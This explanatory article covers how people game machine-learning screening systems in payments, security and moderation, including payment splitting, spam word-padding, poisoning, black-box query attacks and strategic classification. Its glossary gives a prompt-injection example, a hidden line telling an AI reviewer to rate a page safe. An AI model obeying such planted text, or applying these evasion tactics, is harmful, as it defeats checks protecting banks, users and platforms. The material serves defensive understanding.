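# Adversarial risk in AI systems that people profit from gaming: fraud screening, security and content moderation

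## The basic ideas of gaming an AI screening system

Banks, email providers, security companies and social networks use machine-learning models to decide which payments, messages, files and posts get through. Some senders make money when a model approves something it should have blocked, so they alter what they send until it gets through. Computer scientists have studied this problem for more than twenty years, mostly under the name adversarial machine learning.

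Suppose a fraudster gets into somebody's bank account and tries to send $3,000 to an accomplice. The bank blocks the payment. The fraudster then tries $900, which goes through, and sends the rest of the money in similar amounts over the next few days.

The refusal comes from a classifier, a model that assigns an input to a class, here fraudulent or legitimate. It uses features, which are measured properties of the payment such as its amount, the age of the account and whether the customer has paid this recipient before. The classifier computes a score from these features, say between 0 and 1, and the bank compares the score with a threshold it has chosen. If the threshold is 0.8, the bank stops the $3,000 payment, which scores 0.85, and allows the $900 payment, which scores 0.6. The fraudster never sees these numbers, but a refusal followed by an acceptance is enough to suggest which feature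 to change.

The $900 payment is a false negative, a harmful input wrongly let through. A false positive is the opposite mistake, a legitimate input wrongly stopped, such as a customer's real payment to a builder. A threshold of 0.5 would have caught the $900 payment, but it would also have stopped many legitimate payments to builders. Because of this trade-off, the classifier is usually one part of a screening system, a chain of models, fixed rules and human reviewers.

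*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at the payment company Ant International in which someone retried a fixed amount across several cards after refusals, then carried on at a lower amount. A rule written to detect this pattern matched 3.95% of payment histories that ended in fraud and 0.25% of those that ended in a legitimate payment. The pattern was about 16 times as common among frauds, but because fraud is rare, the rule can still flag more honest customers than frauds. If one history in a thousand ended in fraud (an assumed figure), the rule would flag about 40 fraudulent histories and about 2,500 legitimate ones in every million.

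Money launderers have split payments for much longer, to stay below a threshold set by law. A 1970 US statute required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. By the mid-1980s criminals were breaking large sums into smaller deposits, and in 1986 Congress made the splitting itself a crime. Banks now also set their own secret alert thresholds. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) describes the launderer's trade-off ("smurfs" are the people who make the small deposits). One large payment is likely to be detected, while many small ones take time and require helpers. Someone who knows the threshold can reduce both the risk and the effort by keeping each payment just below it.

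By that reasoning, if a secret threshold has leaked, there should be more payments just below it and fewer just above it than a smooth curve fitted to the rest of the data predicts. Jensen and colleagues tested for this pattern in about 300,000 transactions from a Danish bank and found no sign of splitting. In simulations, the test always detected splitting that affected 0.5% of transactions but often missed it at 0.1%, so a few well-informed launderers could have gone undetected. The test could also have missed launderers who stay far below any plausible threshold.

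### Why the incentive matters

The usual way to test a classifier is to hold back part of last year's labelled data during training and count the classifier's mistakes on that part. The count is a good forecast of next year's performance if next year's inputs resemble last year's. Domingos (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the source of the data is independent of what the data miner does. This assumption is false in spam, fraud and intrusion detection, where a classifier can get worse quickly after deployment as its opponents learn to defeat it. In the opening case, the $3,000 attempt would appear in the test data as a success for the bank, but the $900 payment would be missing because nobody had a reason to make it until the bank began refusing larger ones.

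Good defences do not remove the incentive to game a screening system. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), British banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, but criminals still took £703 million that way. The average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled between 2016 and 2025. UK Finance describes this as a move to high volume and low value, and partly credits one-time passcodes and similar checks for the smaller losses. Smaller losses are what we would expect if large thefts became harder, but national averages cannot show whether criminals pick amounts to stay under a threshold. The same report describes investment scams that begin with small payments, which look normal and make the larger payments that follow harder to detect.

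Money also limits what attackers do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that economics drives both sides of practical security. An attacker with enough resources will eventually get through, they argue, and the purpose of a defence is to make attacks more expensive. If an attacker making $900 payments needs four accomplices instead of one, the bank has gained something even though the money still left.

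### Evasion, error and drift

A screening system makes many mistakes that nobody planned. For example, a classifier may pass a thief's purchase because it happens to look like the cardholder's usual shopping. The rate of these ordinary errors should stay roughly steady as long as the inputs do. Evasion, by contrast, means deliberately changing an input so that a trained model wrongly lets it through. The two can be hard to separate in practice, since a thief who gets a purchase through by luck may then repeat it on purpose.

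Inputs also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model, such as holidays, new products and new habits. Any change in the data over time is called concept drift. In the Danish study, Jensen and colleagues compared payments from the last month or two before the bank dropped one of its alert thresholds with payments from a year later, and found no significant difference. When they extended the comparison back into the Covid-19 lockdown, they found a difference, which they attributed to the lockdown. The statistical test can show that payments have changed, but not whether money laundering or shop closures caused the change.

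The malware literature uses the term "drift" more broadly. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, attributes drift to both benign and malicious changes, and distinguishes them by how the probabilities change. If *x* is the features and *y* is the class, a change in *p(y)* means only that fraud has become more or less common. When *p(y|x)* changes, the same features now point to a different class. Evasion tends to produce this second kind of change. For example, once fraudsters move to $900 payments, a $900 payment is more suspicious than it used to be. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), on attacks in network traffic, calls drift permanent and "partly adversarial", and adds that a defender who waits to measure drift will always lag behind an opponent who chooses when it happens.

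The distinction matters to a defender because the remedies differ. Retraining on fresh data deals fairly well with a change in shopping habits because shoppers do not respond to the retraining, whereas fraudsters may. However, it is often impossible to tell the cause from the records. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a burst of coordinated low-value fraud that made up 206 of the 235 confirmed frauds in one week of payment data. Conventional models, including one that was periodically retrained, missed much of it because their latest versions predated the pattern. A system built on a large language model, working from recent transactions, caught about 42 percentage points more of the burst than the conventional model without retraining. The burst was certainly unlike past fraud, but coordination alone does not show that anyone designed it around a particular model.

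### The vocabulary of attacks

Most of the standard terms appear in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST. Communities use these terms differently, so the table gives working definitions, each with an example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changing an input so that a trained model wrongly lets it through | A fraudster lowers a payment until the bank accepts it |
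| Poisoning | Corrupting the data from which a model learns, so that it later makes errors that suit the attacker | Spammers use accounts they control to report their own junk as legitimate mail |
| Adversarial example | An input deliberately altered to make a model err while it still serves the attacker's purpose | A misspelt advert slips past a filter and readers still understand it |
| Threat model | A statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can afford | A thief wants cash, holds ten stolen cards and sees only approvals and refusals |
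| White-box attack | An attack with full knowledge of the model | A former employee with a copy of the model works out which change lowers the score most |
| Black-box attack | An attack that can only submit inputs and observe responses | A seller posts versions of a banned advert and notes which ones stay up |
| Adaptive attack | An attack revised in response to the defence | The bank starts adding up each day's payments, and the fraudster spreads them over a month |
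| Prompt injection | Text placed in content so that a language model reading it treats it as an instruction | A web page contains a hidden line telling an AI reviewer to rate it safe |

The threat model is the most important of these ideas, because every result about attacks depends on one. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, which they consider relatively few. That may be few for a malware author who can check a file privately. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions to public detection tools and revise them until no tool flags them. A card thief, however, would probably run out of cards before making 1,000 attempts. Apruzzese and colleagues add that outsiders can learn little from some systems, because the response may come late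 or be shaped by other systems, and the sender may never know that a model was involved.

A defence can do well against a fixed set of test inputs simply because nobody built those inputs with that defence in mind. Adaptive attacks matter because they are designed around the defence being tested. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of published defences that looked sound against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones. In one study they cite, researchers got past 13 existing defences by designing attacks around them.

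### Spam filters, where the problem first became familiar

Email gave researchers an early look at how people game screening systems, since spam was plentiful and easy to share and its senders plainly wanted to get through. Many researchers treated filtering as text classification. They collected spam and real mail, trained a model and reported its accuracy. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), argued that this covered only part of the problem.

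Part of the argument was about proportions and costs. In one user's mail over a month, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. Losing a real message is also much worse than seeing an unwanted one. Fawcett combined the two considerations in a single quantity, where FN is a false negative and FP a false positive:

*p(spam) × cost(FN) / [p(spam) × cost(FN) + p(legitimate) × cost(FP)]*

This is roughly the share of the possible harm that comes from missed spam rather than lost mail. If a false positive is ten times as harmful as a false negative, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.47 over that one month, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best filter at one end of that range may not be the best at the other, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to rank filters.

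The content of spam also changed, sometimes for reasons unrelated to filters. In April 2003, spam about playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" filled inboxes but soon faded, and the words that identified it became much less useful for detecting spam. Spammers made other changes in response to filters. When filters looked for telltale subject lines and phrases, spammers broke up the words with stray punctuation and invisible code. Some filters then removed these additions and counted them as evidence of spam. Spammers also padded their messages with ordinary words.

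The padding was aimed at Bayesian filters, which learn from past mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. In the simplest version the filter multiplies the evidence together:

*odds of spam = prior odds × the product, over all words, of p(word | spam) / p(word | legitimate)*

A word that is more common in legitimate mail than in spam has a ratio below one and lowers the odds that a message is spam. Words typical of the recipient's own correspondence should therefore help spam get through far more than random words, which should have little effect. Experiments mostly support this. John Graham-Cumming reported in 2004 that only 0.04% of spam padded with random words got past one such filter. He did find a small set of words that worked, after sending 10,000 messages to a single user with a hidden signal that showed which ones had arrived. Blocking the signal ended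 the attack. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek found in 2005 that random and common words failed against a simple Bayesian filter but words characteristic of legitimate mail succeeded. Results differed for other filters, some of which let through messages padded with common words.

People called all of this "Bayesian poisoning", which is confusing because adding innocent words to get spam past a trained filter is evasion. Poisoning happens when the padded messages enter the training data and the filter learns to associate innocent words with spam. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used for both training and testing. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Blocking real mail may help spammers, because a user who loses one important message may stop trusting the filter. Lowd and Meek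 found that regular retraining defeated all the attacks they tried, even when the new training data contained the padded messages.

### From spam to pictures

In 2013 two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, independently showed how to find adversarial examples using the model's gradient. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. Szegedy's group applied the idea to neural networks that classify images. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ that makes the model give *x* + δ a different label from *x*. Spread over thousands of pixels, the change can be invisible to a person. The result was easy to reproduce, and a large literature followed. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and 63% of them focused on computer vision.

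This picture fits payments, files and posts badly, partly because it requires the attacker's changes to be small. A fraudster can cut a payment from $3,000 to $900 without anyone comparing the two, and a spammer can rewrite a whole message as long as the reader still clicks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argues more generally that the rules used in research on small changes do not capture real security concerns.

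The inputs are also much harder to change than pixels. A fraudster can easily alter an amount but can hardly alter the age of an account, and a careless edit to a program may stop it from running. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods borrowed from images tend to produce infeasible examples in such settings, meaning rows of numbers that fool the model but don't correspond to any payment or file that someone could make. A feasible attack is an altered input that could exist in the real setting and that the attacker can produce. Images that a platform moderates are a partial exception because the attacker controls the pixels, though even then the attacker doesn't have to keep the change invisible.

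There is still a case for the image research. Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box attacks as a test against the worst possible opponent. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that nobody can rule out more capable attackers in future, but they object that the attackers on record mostly use simple tactics and that the model is only one component of the system those attackers face.

### The kinds of evidence

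Researchers use several kinds of study to assess the risk in practice, and these answer different questions. Game theory models how a defender and an attacker would behave given their costs and knowledge. Laboratory attacks test whether some change to an input defeats a particular model. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the system, which is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as success. For example, getting a low risk score from a copy of the model does not show that an attacker could move money into an accomplice's account.

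Contests and red-team exercises, in which invited attackers try to break a system, show how far skilled people get in a limited time. Certification tests check whether a product withstands a set list of attacks. Records from deployed systems show what attackers tried and how often the system stopped them, but they omit attacks that succeeded unnoticed. Market prices indicate roughly what it costs to get past a check. Case reports can establish that something has happened at least once, and surveys record how much the people who run these systems say they worry about it.

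## How fraud screening, security and moderation differ as targets

A thief whose attempt fails can lose a stolen card, and a spammer can lose an account, while a malware author who tests in private loses nothing. Because of differences like these, an attack that works on one kind of screening system may be useless against another.

| | Fraud screening | Security | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
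| What the attacker gains | Money or goods, often at once | Access to a computer or a password, which the attacker must still turn into money | An audience for an advert, a scam or abuse |
| What the attacker can change | The amount, the timing and anything applicants report about themselves; account history and credit records only slowly or at a cost | Almost everything in a file or web page | The whole post, and the account behind it |
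| What must survive the change | Value must still reach someone the attacker controls | A file must still run, and a phishing page must still persuade | People must still understand the message |
| What feedback comes back | Approval or refusal, sometimes followed by a later block | Private test results, if the attacker can get the product | Whether the post stays up, often with a reason |
| How soon the defender learns the truth | Quickly if an investigator checks, otherwise weeks later through disputes | When an analyst has a reason to look, which may be months after a break-in | Soon after a user complains, or never |
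| Who pays for errors | Missed fraud: the bank, shop or customer, depending on the law. False alarm: the customer and the shop | Missed attack: mostly the organisation attacked. False alarm: users whose software stops working | Missed post: its readers and victims. Wrongful removal: the speaker |

### What attackers can change and what they have to keep

Someone paying with a stolen card can choose the amount and time of a payment but can't change the card's history. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that fraud models usually rely on features that combine many past payments. The attacker therefore needs a payment that looks innocent alongside the cardholder's earlier purchases, and often no such payment exists. A model may also use information that thieves generally don't know, such as the recent number of frauds at a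 payment terminal. In an earlier study of bank fraud that Lunghi and colleagues describe, the attacker could freely change only two features, the time and the amount.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for fraud and credit-risk models, similarly separates what attackers can influence, such as transaction details and what they report about themselves, from what they cannot freely alter, such as credit-bureau records, internal risk scores and account history. Fraudsters can still get an account with a history by opening one and waiting a year, or by taking over someone else's. If they take over an account, new payments have to resemble its owner's habits to avoid suspicion.

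A malware author controls nearly every byte of a file, as long as the program still runs. Phishing pages, which imitate a real company's site to collect passwords, only have to fool a hurried person, and that may not require a close imitation. Apruzzese and colleagues found live phishing pages with no company logo, although this does not show that the pages fooled anyone.

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a moderation test built from posts on Chinese platforms, measures whether rewritten posts get past a moderation model while their harmful meaning stays recognisable. It scores a way of rewriting posts by the average of *b* × *c*, where *b* is 1 if the model lets the rewritten post through and 0 if it doesn't, and *c* is a language model's estimate of how recognisable the harmful meaning still is. Gibberish may get past the moderation model, but it scores close to zero because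 *c* is close to zero. A single rewrite counts as a success only if *b* is 1 and *c* is at least 0.5.

The best features for a defender are those an attacker cannot change without giving up the purpose of the attack. In payment fraud, the money has to arrive somewhere, so the receiving account is worth examining however ordinary the payment looks. For malware, the equivalent feature is what the program does when it runs. In moderation, it is the meaning of the post, which is much harder to measure than the other two.

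### What each side learns, and when

Lunghi and colleagues note that a card thief cannot treat an approved payment as proof of success, because investigators may examine it later and block the card. Automatic checks also limit how often a thief can use each card, and the bank may update its model while the thief is still studying it. With unlimited cards, a thief could use each one once and finish before the model changed. Lunghi and colleagues do not determine how many cards a realistic attack would need.

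A bank also has to wait to find out which payments were fraudulent. Its investigators can check only a small share of payments, and it learns about many of the other frauds when customers dispute them, which may take weeks. Card networks typically give customers about four months to do so. Until then, an undetected fraud is recorded as a legitimate payment, so a model retrained on last week's data learns to treat the newest frauds as normal. If the bank waits for disputes before retraining, it gets more accurate labels but has to use an older model in the meantime.

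Malware authors can often buy the defender's product and test against it in private. How much this helps depends on where detection happens. A scanner that works offline returns a result immediately, and the vendor never sees the file. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied is much harder to test against. An attacker would have to subscribe to the product, visit their own phishing page and wait for its address to appear on a blocklist, and by then the vendor has the page too. Analysts can usually tell whether a suspicious file is malicious by studying what it does, but they need a reason to pick that file.

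Jian and colleagues model a poster who sees each refusal and rewrites the post until it stays up. This model probably fits a person with an established account better than a bulk spammer. Apruzzese and colleagues report that a post on Facebook has to get past several layers of defence, and that a blocked sender typically cannot tell which layer caught it. The platform may remove the post, ban the account, show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) or take no immediate action, and its response to the same post can vary between attempts.

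Platforms learn about many of the harmful posts they miss from users. *EvoHarmBench* draws on 5,002 posts that got past moderation and were then reported by users. But an advert for illegal goods that only willing buyers see may never draw a complaint. Even after a complaint, reviewers can disagree about whether a post breaks the rules. With a disputed payment, there is usually a definite answer to whether it was fraudulent, though some customers dispute purchases they made themselves.

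### Why rare fraud produces so many false alarms

One dataset that Zeng and colleagues use contains 284,807 card payments, of which 0.17% are fraudulent. A model that approved every payment would be 99.83% accurate on this data but would catch no fraud.

Suppose instead that a classifier catches 80% of frauds and wrongly stops 1% of honest payments. At the same fraud rate, a million payments include 1,700 frauds and 998,300 honest payments. The classifier catches 1,360 of the frauds and stops 9,983 of the honest payments, or about 7.3 honest payments for every fraud caught. If *p* is the share of payments that are fraudulent, the general formula is:

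*honest payments stopped per fraud caught = false positive rate × (1 − p) / (detection rate × p)*

When *p* is 0.17%, (1 − *p*)/*p* multiplies the false positive rate by about 587. To stop only one honest payment per fraud caught, the bank would need to cut its false positive rate from 1% to about 0.14%. In another of the datasets, where 3.5% of online transactions are fraudulent, the original classifier would stop about one honest payment for every three frauds caught. In a mailbox where half the messages are spam, the same error rates would mean one legitimate message lost for every 80 spam messages caught.

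If fraudsters learn to evade the classifier and its detection rate falls to 40%, the ratio rises to 14.7 honest payments stopped per fraud caught, even though the bank stops no more honest payments than before. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed fraud but also stop more honest payments. Banks reduce the problem by asking customers to confirm a payment instead of refusing it.

The same trade-off applies to defences against evasion. Lunghi and colleagues warn that a bank can overestimate the threat and give up accuracy for robustness it doesn't need. It then raises more false alarms or misses more ordinary fraud every day, whether or not a sophisticated attacker appears.

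### Duties to explain and duties to stay silent

The law also affects how much feedback an attacker gets. When a hosting service, such as a social network, removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the service to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The service must identify the rule and the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automation and explain how to challenge it. The service does not have to reveal a score or the features that produced it.

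Even so, an evader learns which rule the post broke, which is more than a fraudster learns from a declined card. The duty also makes it harder for a platform to reduce a post's reach without telling the sender. It exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, so the platform does not have to explain its decisions to bulk spammers.

By contrast, under anti-money-laundering law, a bank that suspects laundering must report it to the authorities, and EU law forbids it from telling the customer that it has made a report or is analysing the case. A new EU regulation will keep this ban when it replaces the current directive in July 2027. In Britain, tipping off a suspect is a crime punishable by prison.

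Ordinary payment fraud falls between the two. EU payment law requires a bank that refuses a payment to notify the customer and, if possible, give the reason, unless another law forbids it. The bank usually wants to talk to the customer anyway, since the customer is probably the victim. So the same bank may text one customer to ask whether a payment is genuine but have to say nothing to another whom it suspects of money laundering. Silence harms honest customers, who cannot correct a suspicion they don't know about, and a launderer can still infer something from a payment that is delayed for days.

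### Who bears the loss

In the EU, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50 of the loss, unless they committed fraud or were grossly negligent. US law caps a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. For online card purchases, network rules often make the shop bear the loss, but the cardholder's bank usually bears it if it verified the buyer, for example with a one-time code.

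These rules change which payments are worth stopping. Say that wrongly stopping an honest payment costs the bank *C*, and that the bank bears a share *s* of a fraud of size *L*. If the probability of fraud is *q*, stopping the payment is the cheaper choice when *q* × *s* × *L* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *C*, or equivalently when:

*q > C / (C + s × L)*

If a false alarm costs $50, a bank that bears the whole loss from the $900 payment in the opening example should stop the payment when the probability of fraud is above about 5%. The cut-off rises to 10% if the bank bears half the loss, and to about 36% if it bears a tenth. A bank that bears none of the loss has no direct financial reason to stop the payment. A fraudster can therefore get past the same classifier far more easily when someone other than the bank bears the loss.

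In Britain, victims who were tricked into sending money themselves used to depend for refunds largely on a voluntary code that not every bank had signed. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most of these victims, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally. This gives the receiving firm a much stronger reason to look for accomplices among its own customers. One objection is that guaranteed refunds make people careless, though firms may refuse to reimburse customers who were grossly negligent.

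Security vendors usually limit their liability by contract, so the organisation that suffers a break-in pays most of the cost. A false alarm can embarrass the vendor more than a missed attack. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software classed a core Windows file as a virus and left many computers restarting repeatedly.

Social networks rarely pay directly for a harmful post that they miss. US law shields them from most liability for what users write, and EU law shields them from liability for illegal content if they don't know about it or act quickly once they do. The EU can still fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the Digital Services Act. Users can appeal when a platform wrongly removes their post, but they often get it back only after its audience has lost interest.

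### People with good reasons to evade moderation

Some people who disguise their posts are doing nothing wrong. Sex educators misspell anatomical words because filters may mistake health information for pornography. On Chinese social media, people have written "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, because censors delete mentions of the real date. In March 2020, users reposted a censored interview with Ai Fen, a doctor in Wuhan, in emoji and in Morse code.

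The spammers and scammers in Jian and colleagues' data use similar methods, including coded expressions and words that sound alike. A classifier that treats disguise as evidence of guilt would catch the doctor's supporters along with the scammers. Jian and colleagues avoid this by defining the task as recognising harmful intent rather than rewriting. However, they selected their posts for harmful content, so their attack success rates do not measure how often a stricter model would silence legitimate speakers.

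Evasion rates are harder to interpret in moderation than in fraud screening, because some people have good reasons to evade moderation, while nobody has a good reason to use a stolen card. A moderation system that nobody could evade would also be very useful to a censor. In fraud screening and security, innocent activity can look malicious. Travellers and users of privacy software can resemble card thieves, and some software companies scramble their code to deter copying, which can make it resemble malware. Most of these people are not trying to get past a classifier, so they affect its false positive rate, not its evasion rate.

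### Where the EU AI Act requires robustness

*Article 15* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model err. They must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article sets no maximum attack success rate and leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the European Commission is supposed to encourage.

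Most of the screening systems discussed so far are not high-risk under the Act. The eight areas that Annex III lists for stand-alone uses, set out by the law firm Cuatrecasas, do not include content moderation. They do include credit scoring, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), the European Commission interprets this exception narrowly, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), so fraud detection must be the system's main purpose. Anti-money-laundering checks do not qualify for the exception, but they seldom need it because they are not usually meant to assess creditworthiness.

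William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* notes that the exception has no equivalent for systems that assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance. An insurer cannot take such a system out of the high-risk class by adding fraud detection to it.

Most security tools are also not classed as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives a system that monitors an energy grid's networks solely for cybersecurity as an example of one that is not high-risk. *Annex I*, an extract from the Act published by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, also excludes face checks from the entry on remote biometric identification if their only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

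A welfare office that uses AI to flag possibly fraudulent claims gets no such exemption. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes this use as high-risk even when a human case handler makes the final decision, because a flag can delay or suspend somebody's benefits. Here the Act regulates systems for the harm they can do to the people they assess, so a bank's payment model can be a far more lucrative target and still fall outside Article 15. Banks must separately protect their computer systems under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025.

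The robustness rule is not yet in force for any of these uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for Annex III systems. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, so a lender could keep an older credit-scoring model outside the rule for years. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the one in the welfare office, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

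## What game theory predicts about a classifier and its opponents

No law sets a maximum attack success rate for a bank's fraud model or an email provider's spam filter, so these companies decide for themselves how much to spend on stopping evasion. Game theory offers one way to decide. The theorist assigns a cost to each change an attacker could make to an input, works out what the attacker would do given those costs, and then looks for the defender's best response.

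### The cheapest disguise

Domingos and four co-authors set up such a game for spam in 2004. The spammer earns a fixed amount for each message that gets through the filter, minus a deduction for each change made to it, because changed messages sell less well. The filter's owner loses a little for each spam message the filter misses and much more for each real message it blocks. Both sides know all these amounts, and the spammer also knows exactly how the filter works.

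The simple Bayesian filter described earlier multiplies together one ratio per word. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each change to a message lowers its score by a definite amount. If the score of a blocked message is some distance above the threshold, the spammer has to solve this problem:

*minimise the total cost of the changes, so that the total fall in the score is at least the distance to the threshold*

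If a message scores three points over the spam threshold, the spammer might get it through with one expensive change that removes three points or three cheap changes that remove one point each. The spammer finds the cheapest combination and uses it only if it costs less than the message will earn.

The filter's owner can do the same calculation in reverse. For each message that arrives, the filter considers every spam message for which this one would be the cheapest disguise, and adds up their probabilities:

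*p(message received | spam) = the sum of p(original | spam) over all originals that the spammer would turn into this message*

A message that only just passes the old filter now looks suspicious, because a spammer who wants to save money would stop there.

Domingos compared an ordinary spam filter with one that anticipates the spammer's changes, using 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer gained 20 units for each spam message delivered and lost one for each word added. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the spammer changed anything and all 481 afterwards. The anticipating filter missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the anticipating filter missed 164.

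This recovery depends on the spammer behaving exactly as predicted. A rational spammer would never send blatant spam that could be disguised at a profit, so the formula gives such a message a probability of zero. By that formula, if a spammer sent them unchanged, the new filter would pass all 387 messages that the ordinary filter originally caught. An email provider could fix this by running both filters.

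When Domingos let the two sides take turns, the game never reached a stable outcome. The spammer added innocent words, the filter learned to associate them with spam, and the spammer stopped using them. The words then looked innocent again and the spammer went back to them, so the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The theory does not guarantee a stable outcome either. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Domingos's proof that one exists covers only a simple version of the game, in which every change either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible.

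### How many attempts an attacker needs

Real spammers don't have a copy of the filter, so Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave the attacker only one message that the filter blocks, one that it accepts, and a test account that shows which further messages arrive. The attacker looks for an accepted message that serves its purpose almost as well as the best one the filter would accept, without trying to reconstruct the filter.

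Their main results concern linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. If the features are continuous, like an amount of money, the attacker can get as close as they like to the least burdensome disguise, and the number of attempts grows only moderately with the number of features. If the features are yes-or-no, like the presence of a word, finding out whether a particular feature ever matters can be computationally intractable. But if all changes are equally burdensome, an attacker who doesn't understand the classifier can still evade it with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

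This doesn't extend to every classifier. Lowd and Meek give the example of a rule that accepts only two of all possible inputs. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying every input.

They also simulated the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median attack changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker could use, and more than half of the attacks came within 17% of the minimum number of changes. But the attacks needed many test messages, with medians from about 9,000 to 261,000 and a worst case of almost 6.5 million. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered.

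Lowd and Meek did not design their method to use few attempts, and the newer black-box methods mentioned earlier need far fewer. The two filters also blocked 10% of legitimate mail, which no provider would tolerate, and a more lenient filter would be easier to evade.

### What a higher threshold costs honest people

Many people who game a classifier are not criminals. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses "gaming" to mean behaviour that breaks no rule but gives someone an unintended advantage. Its introductory example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with many books do better at school. Parents might respond by filling the attic with books that nobody reads.

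In their model the institution moves first and publishes its classifier. A person with features *x* then chooses the features *x′* that maximise:

*benefit of the decision at x′ − cost of moving from x to x′*

Anyone the classifier would already accept changes nothing. Anyone else makes the least costly change that would get them accepted, provided it costs less than acceptance is worth to them, and otherwise changes nothing. The institution knows these costs, so it can allow for the changes when it chooses the classifier.

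Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants from 0 to 100. Their true scores are spread evenly over the scale, and those with a true score of 50 or more will repay. A loan is worth $1,000 to each applicant and each faked point costs $100, so nobody will fake more than ten points. If the lender sets the threshold at 50, the 100 applicants between 40 and 50 will fake their way up to it. If the lender raises the threshold to 60, nobody below 50 will find it worthwhile to reach it, but the 100 good applicants between 50 and 60 will have to fake their scores to get a loan.

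| Threshold | Bad applicants accepted | Good applicants who must pay to pass | Total they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0 | $0 |
| 55 | 50 | 50 | $12,500 |
| 60 | 0 | 100 | $50,000 |

Applicants spend a total of $50,000 on faking at each of the three thresholds. Raising the threshold shifts this spending from bad applicants to good ones. Raising it from 55 to 60 prevents no more bad loans than raising it from 50 to 55, but it costs good applicants three times as much.

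Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden as the average amount that a qualified person must spend to pass. In the example it rises from nothing to $25 and then to $100. They proved that an institution always increases this burden when it becomes more accurate by raising its threshold against gaming, as long as larger improvements cost people more and getting worse costs them nothing.

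The burden can also fall unevenly. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. A higher threshold therefore widens the gap between what creditworthy people in the two groups must spend to pass. If each point also costs one group twice as much, that group's burden doubles at every threshold. Milli and colleagues assumed the cost per point, so their data show who was close to the threshold but not how many people gamed their scores or what they paid.

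Milli and colleagues suggest that institutions choose a threshold between the two extremes, or raise it gradually as people learn how to game it. They mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations. If knowledge spreads this way, a lender that starts with the threshold at 60 burdens good applicants before gaming has become a problem.

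Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal classifier for certain kinds of cost, but for costs in general, even getting close to the optimum is intractable. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticizes their main assumption about costs, under which any change is free in at least one direction. The assumption fits changes in how many books someone owns, because books cost money to buy and nothing to throw away. It doesn't fit a thief who disguises where a purchase came from, because making a purchase from Rome look as if it came from Paris costs money, and so does the reverse.

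### Why applicants fit the model better than criminals

The model fits loan applicants fairly well. An applicant usually wants one loan, can find out roughly what lenders look for, and will spend only a limited amount to get it. The lender and the applicant also both gain when a good applicant gets a loan. Hardt and colleagues give a similar reason for rejecting zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

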